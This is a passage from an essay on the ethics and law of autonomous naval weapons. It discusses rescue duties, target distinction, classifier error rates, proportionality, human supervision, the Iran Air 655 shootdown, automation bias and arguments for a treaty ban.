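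The navy might also have a less respectable reason. A crewed ship can take survivors prisoner, but if a beacon brings the enemy's own rescuers, the sailors they save may be back at sea within weeks. However, shipwrecked sailors are *hors de combat*, so a navy may not count their deaths as an advantage, just as it may not shoot prisoners because they might escape.

Civilian shipping regulators have begun to address the same problem. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says that the code covers search and rescue, and that a ship's master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to come into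 force in 2032.

The code does not apply to warships, but it weakens the claim that rescue makes no sense for a crewless ship. If the owner of an autonomous freighter has to plan for finding people in the water, it is hard to see why a navy should not have to plan for the people its own vehicle puts there.

### When people decide to strike again

The duty to rescue shipwrecked people presupposes a more basic duty not to attack them. Asaro wants a human judgement before each use of force, but this may not protect survivors, even when the person deciding can see them. On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that their government said was carrying drugs. A second strike killed people who had survived the first, according to Good Morning America's report on the *Dena*.

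The White House confirmed that an admiral had ordered the second strike and said that he had acted lawfully. Accounts conflict about what instructions he had received. Members of Congress who watched the video disagreed about whether the survivors were helpless or were trying to right the boat and carry on. Many lawyers reject the government's claim that it was in an armed conflict with drug traffickers. If they are right, the people aboard were not lawful targets even in the first strike.

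By all accounts, people rather than software chose to strike again. If the survivors were helpless, human control did not secure them even the most basic respect they were owed. That counts against the view that involving a person in the decision is enough. It doesn't refute Asaro, who regards human judgement as necessary but also demands time, information and accountability. The case gives some support to his demand for accountability, because Congress could question the admiral about his reasons.

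The facts of the *Laconia* attack are less disputed. The submarine was showing a Red Cross flag, with survivors on her deck and lifeboats in tow. The bomber's crew saw this, flew off and radioed for instructions. Their base ordered them to sink her, and they went back and dropped their bombs. People in the aircraft and on the ground had both exercised judgement, but this did not protect the survivors. A machine with a fixed rule against attacking near lifeboats would not have bombed them.

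But no such rule would have started the rescue, which the submarine's captain began without orders after hearing men in the water calling out in Italian. A vehicle that did only what its orders required would have continued its patrol.

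## Whether a machine can tell lawful targets at sea

An order to attack only lawful targets protects nobody unless the vehicle can recognise them. Sparrow and Lucas agree that this is easier at sea than on land, where critics of autonomous weapons have a strong case that machines can't do it. A robot hunting fighters in a town would have to tell a man with a rifle from a man with a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Sparrow adds that in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour without taking part in the fighting.

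### Fewer ships, clearer signals

Sparrow and Lucas conclude that if robots can ever distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones anywhere, they will do so on and under the sea, because it holds relatively few vessels and sensors can tell warships from civilian ships fairly well. In an article of his own, Sparrow wrote that existing systems could already reliably tell military from civilian objects in limited settings like this, so the claim that machines will never be able to do so "simply looks false".

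Lawful targets are easiest to identify underwater, because few civilian submarines are as large as military ones or sound like them. A vehicle that detects the sound of a big submarine in mid-ocean can classify it as military with near certainty, but it can't identify which navy the submarine belongs to with the same confidence.

Disguise is also harder for a ship than for a soldier. Warships may lawfully fly false flags, but Sparrow and Lucas expect a machine to go by a ship's sound or radar outline, which the crew can't easily change. This argument is weaker for small boats. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, describes attacks on Red Sea shipping in which Houthi forces from Yemen used fishing boats as camouflage and put dummies aboard uncrewed craft. A navy that expects such attacks has reason to suspect every fishing boat, including innocent ones.

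### Four hard cases

Sparrow and Lucas say a machine would still have difficulty recognizing neutral warships, ships that have surrendered, ships too damaged to fight, and merchant ships that may be helping the enemy.

To spare a neutral warship, the vehicle must identify the ship's nationality as well as its type. Greece and Turkey, for example, both operate frigates of the German MEKO 200 design, so an enemy of only one of them could not rely on the class alone. Sparrow and Lucas think the machine would have to infer a ship's identity from its past movements and current behaviour, and they leave open whether computers will ever do this well. A vehicle that has listened to a ship for only twenty minutes has very little data on its past movements.

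A machine might instead recognise the individual ship, because each one's machinery sounds slightly different. Tyagi (2026), in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, tested this on public hydrophone recordings, using a program to compare 96 of them with a library of 40 ships recorded on other occasions. The program's first choice was the right ship 25 per cent of the time. An automated version of the traditional method, which matches the steady tones of a ship's machinery, was right 26 per cent of the time, and the two combined were right 35 per cent of the time. That is far better than guessing, but Tyagi concludes that the results are good enough to give a human analyst a shortlist, not to identify a ship. Tyagi works for a company and has applied for a patent on the method, so has little reason to understate its accuracy. Navies have better sensors and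 secret libraries of warship sounds, so they may do better.

A simpler solution is to let the vehicle attack only ships that are firing weapons. Sparrow and Lucas object that this would make the vehicle much less useful for striking an enemy fleet or closing an area. The rule would also not protect a neutral frigate that was shooting down a stray missile.

To respect a surrender, the vehicle must be able to detect it. A camera might recognise a white flag or signal lights at close range in good weather, but passive sonar could not. Sparrow suggests that combatants might carry a "surrender beacon", and thinks this more practical for ships and vehicles than for individual soldiers. A beacon would have to survive the damage that led to the surrender, and reach a submerged vehicle by sound. The enemy could also switch it on to escape and then resume fighting. A captain who sees a white flag may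 also suspect a trick, but he can watch what the crew does next. If the ship surrenders after the launch, the outcome also depends on whether the vehicle counts as a vessel or a weapon.

A crippled ship may give no signal at all. The vehicle would have to determine whether she can still fight, and Sparrow points out that a ship that has lost her guns, or that needs all hands to stay afloat, won't always look different on radar or infrared. Her engines may be silent because she is sinking or because she has stopped to listen for submarines. People sometimes recognise a helpless ship because they know how crews behave then, and Sparrow and Lucas require a machine to do at least as well. A submarine captain who fires at a distant contact may not know her condition either, so matching him is a lower standard than it seems. But a captain who has just hit a ship knows that he should look again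 before firing a second torpedo. A navy could program the vehicle to hold fire after one hit, though some dangerous ships would then escape.

Whether a merchant ship has lost its protection from attack may depend on its cargo, and radar and sonar cannot show whether a hold contains ammunition or tractors. A boarding party could check, but an autonomous craft doesn't carry one. The information would have to come from port records, intercepted messages or spies, and someone would have to interpret it before launch. The navy can easily comply with the law in this case by programming the vehicle never to attack merchant ships. It would give up some lawful attacks but could still use the vehicle against warships. The same approach would not work in the other three cases, because a vehicle that spared every warship would be useless.

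### What 99 per cent accuracy means

Apart from the hard cases, a machine must still tell which of the ordinary ships it meets are lawful targets. How often it attacks the wrong ship depends on both the quality of its software and what else is in the water.

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of hostile vessels and 99 per cent of all others, and the vehicle using it attacks everything flagged as hostile. On average, the vehicle meets 200 ships on a patrol in a busy strait, 4 of them hostile, and 5 submerged contacts on a patrol in deep water, 4 of them hostile.

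| | Busy strait | Submerged contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vessels | 4 | 4 |
| Other vessels | 196 | 1 |
| Hostile vessels flagged | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Other vessels flagged | 1.96 | 0.01 |
| Share of attacks that are wrong | 33% | 0.25% |

The same software is wrong in a third of its attacks in the strait and in about one in 400 underwater. Both rates follow from a general formula that *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to searches for rare targets. If a fraction π of all contacts is hostile, and the classifier flags a fraction s of the hostile ones and q of the others, the share of flagged contacts that are hostile is sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)). When π is small, even a low q produces many wrongful attacks.

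To make the strait as safe as the deep water by this measure, engineers would have to reduce the classifier's error rate on innocent ships from one in 100 to one in 19,600. They could get part of the way by raising the threshold for flagging a ship as hostile. If the classifier then flagged only half of the hostile ships but one innocent ship in 1,000, about 9 per cent of its attacks would be on innocent ships. The navy would miss two out of four targets and sink an innocent ship on about one patrol in five.

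If a maker claims that a system is 99 per cent accurate, a navy therefore learns little about whether it may use the system. Lucas would have a navy test the machine under certain conditions, and these need to include the mix of shipping as well as the depth and the weather. The classifier's score also doesn't count some wrongful attacks as errors. If the vehicle sinks an enemy destroyer that has surrendered, the attack is wrongful even though the classifier identified the ship correctly.

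### Confining the weapon to an area

Sparrow would address much of this by restricting where autonomous weapons operate and what they may attack. He thinks a carefully delineated "kill box" might greatly reduce the risk of attacking illegitimate targets. The arithmetic supports him, because moving the vehicle from the strait to the deep water cut the proportion of its attacks that were wrongful by a factor of about 130 without any improvement in the software. The gain comes from the officer's choice of area, so it depends on how well she knows what is there.

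That knowledge goes out of date. Once the vehicle has sunk the four hostile submarines, or they have left, the only remaining contact is innocent and any further attack will be wrong. An officer who restricts the area should therefore also limit how long the vehicle may operate and how many torpedoes it may fire.

The one innocent contact is also more likely to be a neutral navy's submarine than a civilian craft, since there are so few civilian submarines. A classifier trained only to tell military submarines from civilian ones will flag the neutral submarine as readily as the hostile ones, and one attack in five will be wrong. So in the part of the sea where military targets are easiest to find, it may also be hard to tell whose they are, because neutral submarines hide too and their governments won't usually tell a country at war where they are.

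On the surface of the sea, an attacker might try to create a suitable area by warning civilians to leave. Sparrow rightly calls this more controversial, since some crews won't hear the warning and some fishermen can't afford to obey it. Under the San Remo Manual, a navy that declares a zone still has its duties inside it. Sparrow also concedes that confining the weapon does not make it much better at recognising a ship that has surrendered or can no longer fight.

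### How well machines recognise ships

Recent public tests suggest that 99 per cent is a generous assumption for sound alone. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on recordings from two hydrophones about 100 metres deep in the Strait of Georgia, off western Canada. The programs sorted five-second clips into tugs, tankers, cargo ships, passenger ships and background noise. The ships were within two kilometres, and no clip in the main test came from a ship used in training. The best program was right 66.5 per cent of the time.

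When the researchers let clips of the same ships appear in both training and testing, as earlier studies often had, the same program scored about 83 per cent. On an older set of recordings the difference was much larger, 89 per cent with this overlap and 42 per cent without it. The programs had partly learned to recognise particular ships instead of kinds of ship.

The lower figures are a better guide to how well a weapon would recognise the vessels it must spare. A navy may have recorded many of the enemy's warships in peacetime, so identifying one of them would be more like the easier test. It won't have recorded every ferry and trawler, and the ferry in the earlier example had new engines. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships in the training data raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. If that trend continued, which is doubtful, reaching 99 per cent by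 adding ships alone would take about thirteen doublings, which would require more ships than exist in the world.

However, 66.5 per cent is not an estimate of how often a weapon would choose the wrong target. The test had no category for warships, so it doesn't show how often a program would mistake a civilian ship for one. Mistaking a tanker for a cargo ship does no harm if the vehicle may attack neither. A vehicle could also listen for much longer than five seconds and combine several sensors. But the test was easier in other ways, because the ships were close, were not trying to be quiet and had no enemy nearby making false noises.

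Tests with other sensors have similar limits. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review, reports that ripples, clouds and wakes easily cause false and missed detections at sea. The only public set of paired images in two infrared bands known to the *LSFDNet* (2025) team contained just 28 different ships, so the team collected its own images near the shore. A newer collection, in *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning* (2026), covers cargo ships, fishing boats, sand dredgers and speedboats, but no warships. In *Focus3D* (2025), engineers tried an imaging radar on ships that happened to pass their test site. They had no independent measurements of how the ships were moving, and said only that the results were good enough to justify a more detailed validation.

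Reifschneider's study comes closer to combat, though it concerns the defence of a port. Reifschneider tested whether printed patches on a boat's hull could deceive a camera system. The patches hid the boat in up to 29 per cent of attempts, but none of 420 configurations made the system label a hostile boat as harmless. Because an attacker can physically disguise a boat without such patches, Reifschneider then assumed that the disguise had worked and joined recorded tracks of real vessels to simulated attacks to test whether the boat's movement would reveal it as hostile.

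A check on how fast a boat was approaching the port caught 94 to 95 per cent of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by craft posing as recreational boats. Combined with a second check on speed, it flagged 4.9 per cent of all innocent approaches and 12.3 per cent of those by recreational boats. This is tolerable if an alarm sends a guard to look. If an alarm fired a gun, the system would shoot at about twelve of every 100 innocent recreational boats that approached. A human crew might also make mistakes under such pressure, but the study did not test one.

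None of these studies measured whether a machine can tell an enemy warship from a neutral one in battle, and navies seldom publish their own results. Public evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes Sparrow's statement that reliable systems already exist for limited settings. Outsiders have reason to ask for the test data before accepting that statement.

### Enemy sailors and fishing grounds

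An attack on the right ship may still do too much harm. Attacking a destroyer alone in mid-ocean raises little difficulty under the legal test, but Sparrow and Lucas understand the moral rule to count harm to her crew as well. Killing combatants is usually justified because it helps to defeat the enemy, so a sailor's death that brings no advantage lacks that justification, even though he was a lawful target. They suspect that this might also explain the duty to rescue, since rescuing survivors prevents deaths that were not needed to achieve the attack's aim.

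Under existing law, attackers should consider damage to the marine environment and limit it where they can. But spilled oil can deprive fishing villages of their living for years after the war, and many people think a reef has value apart from its usefulness. A moral judgement has to give weight to both the villagers' losses and the reef, even where no rule sets how much.

Some parts of judging proportionality are easier at sea than on land. Fewer civilians are at risk, and fewer units take part in a battle, each with fewer options, so a computer could more plausibly estimate what sinking one ship would achieve. It is harder to predict how many of the crew will die, because the same torpedo might sink the ship or only damage it. The value of sinking it may also depend on fighting on land and in the air. Sparrow and Lucas judge that proportionality remains a harder problem than distinction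 for autonomous weapons at sea.

Lucas hopes machines will solve this problem, and Sparrow doubts they will. Who is right may depend on the part of the judgement in question. Suppose an enemy naval tanker with 10,000 tonnes of fuel is passing 30 kilometres from a fishing coast. A captain with five minutes to decide can't work out where the oil will go, whereas a program with data on wind and currents can make a fair estimate. This supports Lucas. But the estimate doesn't settle how many ruined livelihoods sinking the tanker would justify, and the answer changes if it is on its way to refuel an invasion fleet.

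An officer could decide part of this in advance by forbidding attacks on tankers within, say, 200 kilometres of land. That rule would sometimes prevent an attack important enough to justify the damage to the coast, and on a windy day oil from a tanker outside the limit might still reach land. A rule made before launch is less likely to go wrong for a destroyer in deep water, unless the war is nearly over and sinking the ship would bring little military advantage.

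### How far the vehicle must go to check

The San Remo Manual requires attackers to take "all feasible measures to gather information" about whether an attack would endanger anything that isn't a military objective. This duty may be heavier for a vehicle with no crew, so Sparrow and Lucas suggest that such a vehicle might have to launch sensor buoys, surface, signal for a person's permission or use active sonar, which detects objects by the echo of a sound pulse but reveals the vehicle's position. Even if the vehicle were as reliable as a person, a second opinion would be a further precaution. On the strongest version of this argument, it is always wrong for the vehicle to attack without asking a person, because asking puts no crew at risk.

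Sparrow and Lucas describe two replies based on military need. The first is that a precaution may not be "feasible" if it would probably get the vehicle destroyed, even with nobody aboard, because a navy needs its craft to survive long enough to be useful. The second, a familiar one, is that friendly forces may be relying on the vehicle.

An invented example shows how much the replies differ. Suppose that surfacing to look carries a one in five chance of losing the vehicle, and that there is a one in 100 chance that the contact is a ferry with 300 people aboard, all of whom would die in an attack. Attacking without looking would then kill three civilians on average. If only the vehicle is at stake, the navy should look. But if losing the vehicle would lead to twenty deaths in a convoy that it protects, looking would lead to four deaths on average, and the second reply is a serious argument.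 A navy would need some evidence for the figure of twenty, since it could say that somebody might depend on almost any weapon.

Both replies omit the option of letting the contact go. A vehicle that cannot identify a contact with confidence can stay hidden and hold its fire, which endangers neither the ferry nor the machine. This may mean missing a target, which is sometimes a serious loss, as when the contact may be about to attack the convoy. In most other cases, the need to keep the vehicle safe is a reason to stay submerged but does not justify firing.

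## What a human in the decision contributes

An underwater vehicle that surfaces to request permission to fire may reveal itself to the enemy. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on what the person who answers contributes to the decision. One reason to involve a person is that they improve the outcome, for instance by noticing that the supposed destroyer is a ferry. The other is that a person's judgement is part of what makes a killing permissible, so sinking even the right ship without it would be wrong.

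When the machine is very good, whether a human is still needed in the decision depends on the reason for having one. Suppose an officer ashore carefully reviews 5,000 attacks that a vehicle proposes and approves them all, and the vehicle was right every time. Her review didn't improve any of the outcomes, so anyone who wanted her there only for that purpose could remove her. Someone who thinks killing needs a human judgement would say that she had done her job by judging each attack.

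Lucas argues for human supervision mainly on the grounds that it improves outcomes. If trials showed that supervised machines attack no fewer wrong targets than unsupervised ones, his only remaining reason to keep the supervisor would be his precept on oversight.

Asaro's argument rests on human judgement itself. He argues for a duty not to hand the decision to kill to a machine, however few errors the machine makes. Evidence that supervisors approve every attack within two seconds, for example, could still show that an arrangement fails his test.

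Sparrow also relies mostly on the second reason, because he wants someone who can answer for the killing and thinks that sending a robot expresses contempt. Evidence about what people think sending a robot expresses could count against his claim about contempt, but not against the duty Asaro describes.

### In, on and out of the loop

In military writing, the "loop" is the sequence of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and attacking. With a person in the loop, the weapon needs that person's approval for each attack. A person on the loop can stop an attack but does not have to approve it, and a person out of the loop plays no part after activation. The difference between the first two arrangements matters most when the person does nothing. If the enemy jams the communications link, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while one that only allows a veto attacks.

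A navy might compromise by letting the vehicle attack when its software gives a target identification a high confidence score, and having it refer the decision to a human when the score is low. The objection is that the score does not reliably show when a human is needed, because trained classifiers sometimes give high scores to things unlike anything in their training data. The software that mistook a ferry with new engines for a landing ship might have given that identification a high score, in which case the vehicle would not have referred the decision to a human.

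Simple triggers avoid part of this problem. The vehicle would need only a chart and a counter to request human approval before any attack within 50 kilometres of a ferry route, or before any second attack. But engineers can write triggers only for circumstances they have thought of and the vehicle can detect, and a chart doesn't show whether a ship has surrendered.

### How long a person has

Even a good supervisor may have too little time against missiles. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 20 kilometres away. The missile would arrive in about 65 seconds at 306 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 20 seconds at 1,020 metres a second.

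The crew can't use all of that time to decide. In the table, they must destroy the incoming missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship, the radar needs five seconds to establish a track, and their own missile needs three seconds to reach the target.

| | 306 metres a second | 1,020 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the ship | 65 s | 20 s |
| Missile comes within 3 km | 56 s | 17 s |
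| Time left to decide | 48 s | 9 s |
| Time left for each, if eight arrive together | 6 s | 1 s |

With nine seconds to decide, a person can approve an engagement but can check very little, and with one second can hardly read the screen. This is a good argument for automatic defence against missiles, but it has little bearing on attacks against ships, because a destroyer moving at 30 knots takes more than 20 minutes to cover the same 20 kilometres. An autonomous vehicle following the destroyer could usually wait for a person's decision if it had a way to communicate with that person.

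### Asking from under water

Radio is a poor way for a submerged weapon to contact a human, because seawater conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves. The signal's strength falls to about 37 per cent of its value over each "skin depth", which in ordinary seawater is roughly 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz. The skin depth is 8 centimetres at 10 million hertz, a common frequency for long-distance radio, 1.8 metres at 20,000 hertz, and about 29 metres at 76 hertz.

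Navies therefore send orders to submarines at very low frequencies, from huge antennas on land. A signal at about 20,000 hertz reaches an antenna about 10 or 20 metres down. Until 2004 the US Navy also ran a 76-hertz transmitter that could reach submarines at much greater depths, but it took about 15 minutes to send three letters. Submarines can't reply by either method because they can't carry a large enough antenna.

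To send a question to a human, a submerged vehicle has to raise a mast or buoy to the surface or use sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message to a ship 100 kilometres away and the reply would take at least 133 seconds. That delay is tolerable, but sound carries little data over such distances, and an enemy might hear it.

A submerged vehicle can therefore receive a recall order much more easily than it can transmit a query about a particular ship. People ashore might be able to end its patrol but not to judge any of its attacks, which would not satisfy Asaro.

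If the vehicle transmits only "enemy destroyer, 97 per cent", the officer ashore can do little more than trust the label. She contributes to the outcome if she has other information, such as a satellite picture or a report that a neutral frigate left port that morning.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of the USS *Vincennes* had far better information than this, and several minutes to use it. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the data tapes from the ship's Aegis system with the crew's reports.

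| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only the airliner's assigned code, 6760 | Also a military signal linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | Not something Aegis could identify | F-14 fighter |

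The military signal may have come from another aircraft. An operator had pointed his identification equipment at the airfield and apparently did not move it as the airliner flew on. The label "F-14" then spread through the ship's control room. Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship turned sharply to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

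People in the control room had chances to correct the mistake. One officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers also held his fire at 20 nautical miles, although his air-defence adviser wanted to shoot, because the aircraft was emitting none of the radar signals that might have confirmed an attack. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, later said he had judged the aircraft no threat.

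Then an operator on the *Vincennes* began calling out that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The adviser passed this on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. The airliner had not answered repeated warnings. Rogers fired when it was about 10 miles away, and all 290 people aboard died.

The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his ship's own system. In that respect human judgement made the outcome worse. By holding back earlier, he had gained more than a minute, but nobody used the time to check the altitude.

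An automatic Aegis might still have shot down the airliner, depending on the rules people had written for it in advance. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile". If the system had been set to fire at any such aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles, it would have fired sooner than Rogers did. A rule to spare every climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have let the airliner pass, but it might also have let through an Iranian fighter that climbed and transmitted a civilian code.

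The tapes are better evidence than the inquiry's verdict because American officers were investigating their own forces. They found nobody in the US Navy culpable and held Iran partly responsible. American officers also disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that Crowe had first announced that the plane was diving and outside its usual air corridor, both of which the inquiry found to be wrong.

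If killing requires a human judgement, it is harder to say what Rogers contributed. He weighed the threat and delayed at some risk to his ship. But he thought he was deciding whether to attack a fighter pilot, so he gave the passengers none of the consideration they were due. Asaro can say that Rogers lacked the time and information that Asaro thinks such a decision requires. Sparrow can point out that Rogers was at least there to explain himself, which is worth something to the victims' relatives.

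### People who trust the machine too much

The crew of the *Vincennes* believed one another rather than a machine's correct data. The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and its operators accepted that classification.

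Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this tendency in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. They gave students a simulated flying task that included watching gauges, which were always accurate. Some students also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

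Experienced airline pilots in a simulator made errors similar to those of students in a laboratory, so professional training does not fully prevent them. Sailors might still take more care than the students, whose mistakes couldn't kill anybody. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. Navies should therefore be wary of short courses that teach supervisors only a little about AI.

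Invented figures can illustrate the effect of automation bias. Suppose a vehicle wrongly proposes attacks on 100 of the 10,000 innocent ships it meets. If a supervisor checks each proposal independently and wrongly approves only 2 per cent, two innocent ships come under attack. If she accepts 65 per cent, as the students did, 65 come under attack, which is dreadful but still fewer than the 100 that would be attacked without a supervisor.

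A person who can only veto attacks cannot directly add to the wrongful ones, but she may do so indirectly if engineers accept worse software because they expect her to catch its mistakes. The danger is greater when she is also allowed to attack against the software's advice, as a frightened crew might. Where there is a communications link, a navy that cared only about sparing innocent ships should therefore require both the software and the person to approve each attack, though it would then miss more lawful targets.

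A final veto also comes late in the process. Software may already have determined which contacts the supervisor sees and how urgent they look. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (*International Affairs*, 2025) concludes that such systems are active participants in decisions, not passive tools. That may overstate their agency, but a supervisor who sees only what the software has selected has less information to judge with than her title implies.

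### Meaningful human control

Campaigners have tried to rule out nominal supervision by demanding "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 popularised in 2013. They want people to understand and influence an attack enough for it to count as theirs. Both reasons for involving a person support this demand. Someone who understands the weapon and the area is more likely to prevent a mistake than someone who merely presses a button, and only someone who has really considered an attack can answer for it.

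American policy uses a looser standard. The Pentagon's directive requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. A commander could argue that, for a vehicle in deep water, this standard requires no human judgment after launch.

A similar argument can be made about "meaningful human control", because one account of it doesn't require anyone to be watching when a weapon fires. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that a system is under such control if it meets two conditions. It must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. It must also be possible to trace its actions back to at least one person who understands what it can do and her own responsibility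 for it.

The vehicle that sank the destroyer could meet the second condition if the officer who launched it understood it well. Meeting the first depends on what the vehicle can detect. It would have fired even if the destroyer had surrendered, so on this account the officer had less control than the good result suggests.

Some defenders think a weapon can be permissible without any human control over individual attacks. Renic and Schwarz discuss Deane-Peter Baker's version of this argument in *Crimes of Dispassion*. Baker holds that autonomous weapons reflect the intentions of the people who employ them, that those people can control them, and that nobody cedes the decision to kill. If so, the decision to launch can supply all the human judgement needed. One could call this meaningful control exercised earlier, but it would still permit the vehicle that most campaigners want to forbid.

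Renic and Schwarz call such observations "true but incomplete". They argue that much of this software is harder to verify because engineers train it instead of writing out its rules, and because it is updated frequently. They also cite Thompson Chengeta, who argues that people who design a machine to make all the critical decisions have delegated the responsibility to judge. These replies are strong when a vehicle keeps adjusting its classifier on patrol, because the version the officer approved no longer exists when the vehicle fires. They are weaker when the vehicle has a fixed list of ship signatures and a small area to search.

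### What killing by system does to those who kill

Renic and Schwarz also argue that systematic killing degrades the people who carry it out as well as those it targets. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described how people lose their normal inhibitions against violence. Authorities approve the killing, so those below them feel less responsible. Dividing the work into small, routine tasks leaves fewer occasions to ask whether it is right. Those who take part come to regard the victims as less than human and lose some of their own capacity to act as moral agents.

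Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to intensify all of this. They think operators would defer to a machine that seemed more rational than they were. An operator with seconds to react would barely be able to intervene and would become "the .exe module in the wider computational network".

Renic and Schwarz draw their evidence from history. In Vietnam, the US military measured success partly by counting enemy dead, which encouraged soldiers to treat almost anyone as an enemy. Barack Obama later said of the American drone programme that its machinery "started becoming too easy". They also discuss colonial wars and Nazi genocide, but deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to these.

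But people took part in the decisions to kill in all these examples. The examples are good evidence that organisations can wear down their members' judgement, but weaker evidence about what happens when a machine replaces some of those people. A supervisor's judgement may suffer more from approving a hundred attacks a day than an officer's does from launching one vehicle. Renic and Schwarz cite Cappuccio and colleagues, who argue that autonomous weapons could relieve military personnel of the burden of killing and spare them moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something one believes to be wrong. Renic and Schwarz could answer that an officer who feels no burden after sinking a ship has lost something she ought to have.

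War at sea was highly systematic long before computers. In the Second World War the German submarine command measured its success by the tonnage of shipping it sank, which leaves out the crews. Yet the captain who torpedoed the *Laconia* began to rescue the survivors after he heard men calling from the water. An officer two thousand kilometres away would not have heard them. This supports Renic and Schwarz, but it is a reason to keep people near enough to see what they have done, and a supervisor ashore watching a list of contacts is no nearer than the officer who launched the vehicle.

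### When software plans the operation

A rule that a person must approve each attack may also miss earlier decisions. In *Robots and Respect Revisited*, Sparrow turns from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. An operation can be autonomous even if its weapons are not, because software may plan it while people fire every weapon.

Suppose a program that runs a naval campaign orders a crewed submarine to sink a particular enemy supply ship at noon, because it has calculated that the attack will draw escorts away from a convoy 300 kilometres to the north. The submarine's captain identifies the ship correctly, checks that no ferry is near and fires. He is a human in the loop by any definition, but he doesn't know the reason for killing this crew today. The staff ashore may not know it either if they approved the plan because the program ranked it first.

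The captain has judged whether the ship is a lawful target. But perhaps nobody has judged whether sinking it was worth the deaths, which Asaro thinks the law requires a person to consider. Armed forces are already moving in this direction. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the Pentagon, in a January 2026 memo, envisaged AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". A navy that gave software the planning but kept a captain aboard every submarine would comply with a rule that only required a person to fire.

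## Whether a ban is justified

Many campaigners want a treaty that would forbid autonomous weapons altogether, instead of just requiring a person to fire. To justify a ban, they have to identify a class of weapons that states can define, give a reason to forbid the whole class, including its use in attacks that would otherwise be lawful, and show that the ban would do more good than harm. Showing that some uses are wrong is not enough, since people misuse every kind of weapon at times.

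A ban could be justified even if some uses are not wrong. A speed limit stops some people from driving fast safely, because the police can't assess each driver's skill. Similarly, states might forbid the attack on the destroyer, even if it wronged nobody, if they could find no workable rule that allowed it but prevented the attack on the ferry. Conversely, a ban might do harm even if every use is wrong, for example if only the most careful navies obeyed it.

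### A line drawn in advance

Asaro would build a treaty around his principle that a person must judge each use of force. He regards this as new in arms control because it would address how people decide to use weapons, whereas earlier treaties dealt with particular weapons and their effects.

Anderson and Waxman assumed that autonomous weapons were inevitable and would arrive in small steps. Asaro disputes the inevitability by comparing these weapons to the light bulb, which seems inevitable only in hindsight. Many attempts to sell one failed, and the bulb that succeeded depended on companies that supplied electricity. Governments can decide not to adopt a weapon even when engineers can build it.

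Asaro thinks the small steps by which weapons gain autonomy are a reason for a ban. Suppose a navy lets an armed boat finish an attack that its operator has ordered if the radio link fails. A year later it lets the boat go on to attack a second ship in the same convoy, then any ship of that class nearby, and finally whatever its software ranks as most threatening. Each change looks minor compared with the one before, so the officers who approve them may never consider whether they would have accepted the final arrangement at the start. Under Asaro's principle, the navy could not let the boat attack the second ship, because nobody decided to attack it. The limit becomes less clear if negotiators exempt missile defences, as he would allow, since navies could then describe other weapons as defensive.

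Asaro also wanted states to ban autonomous weapons before they spread, as states did in 1995 with lasers designed to blind people permanently. Asaro wrote in 2012 that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) mentions growing reports that armed forces are already using them. As Asaro points out, states can still ban a weapon that is in use. This is harder, though, because by then officers have planned around it and manufacturers have contracts to lose.

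### Evil in itself, by agreement

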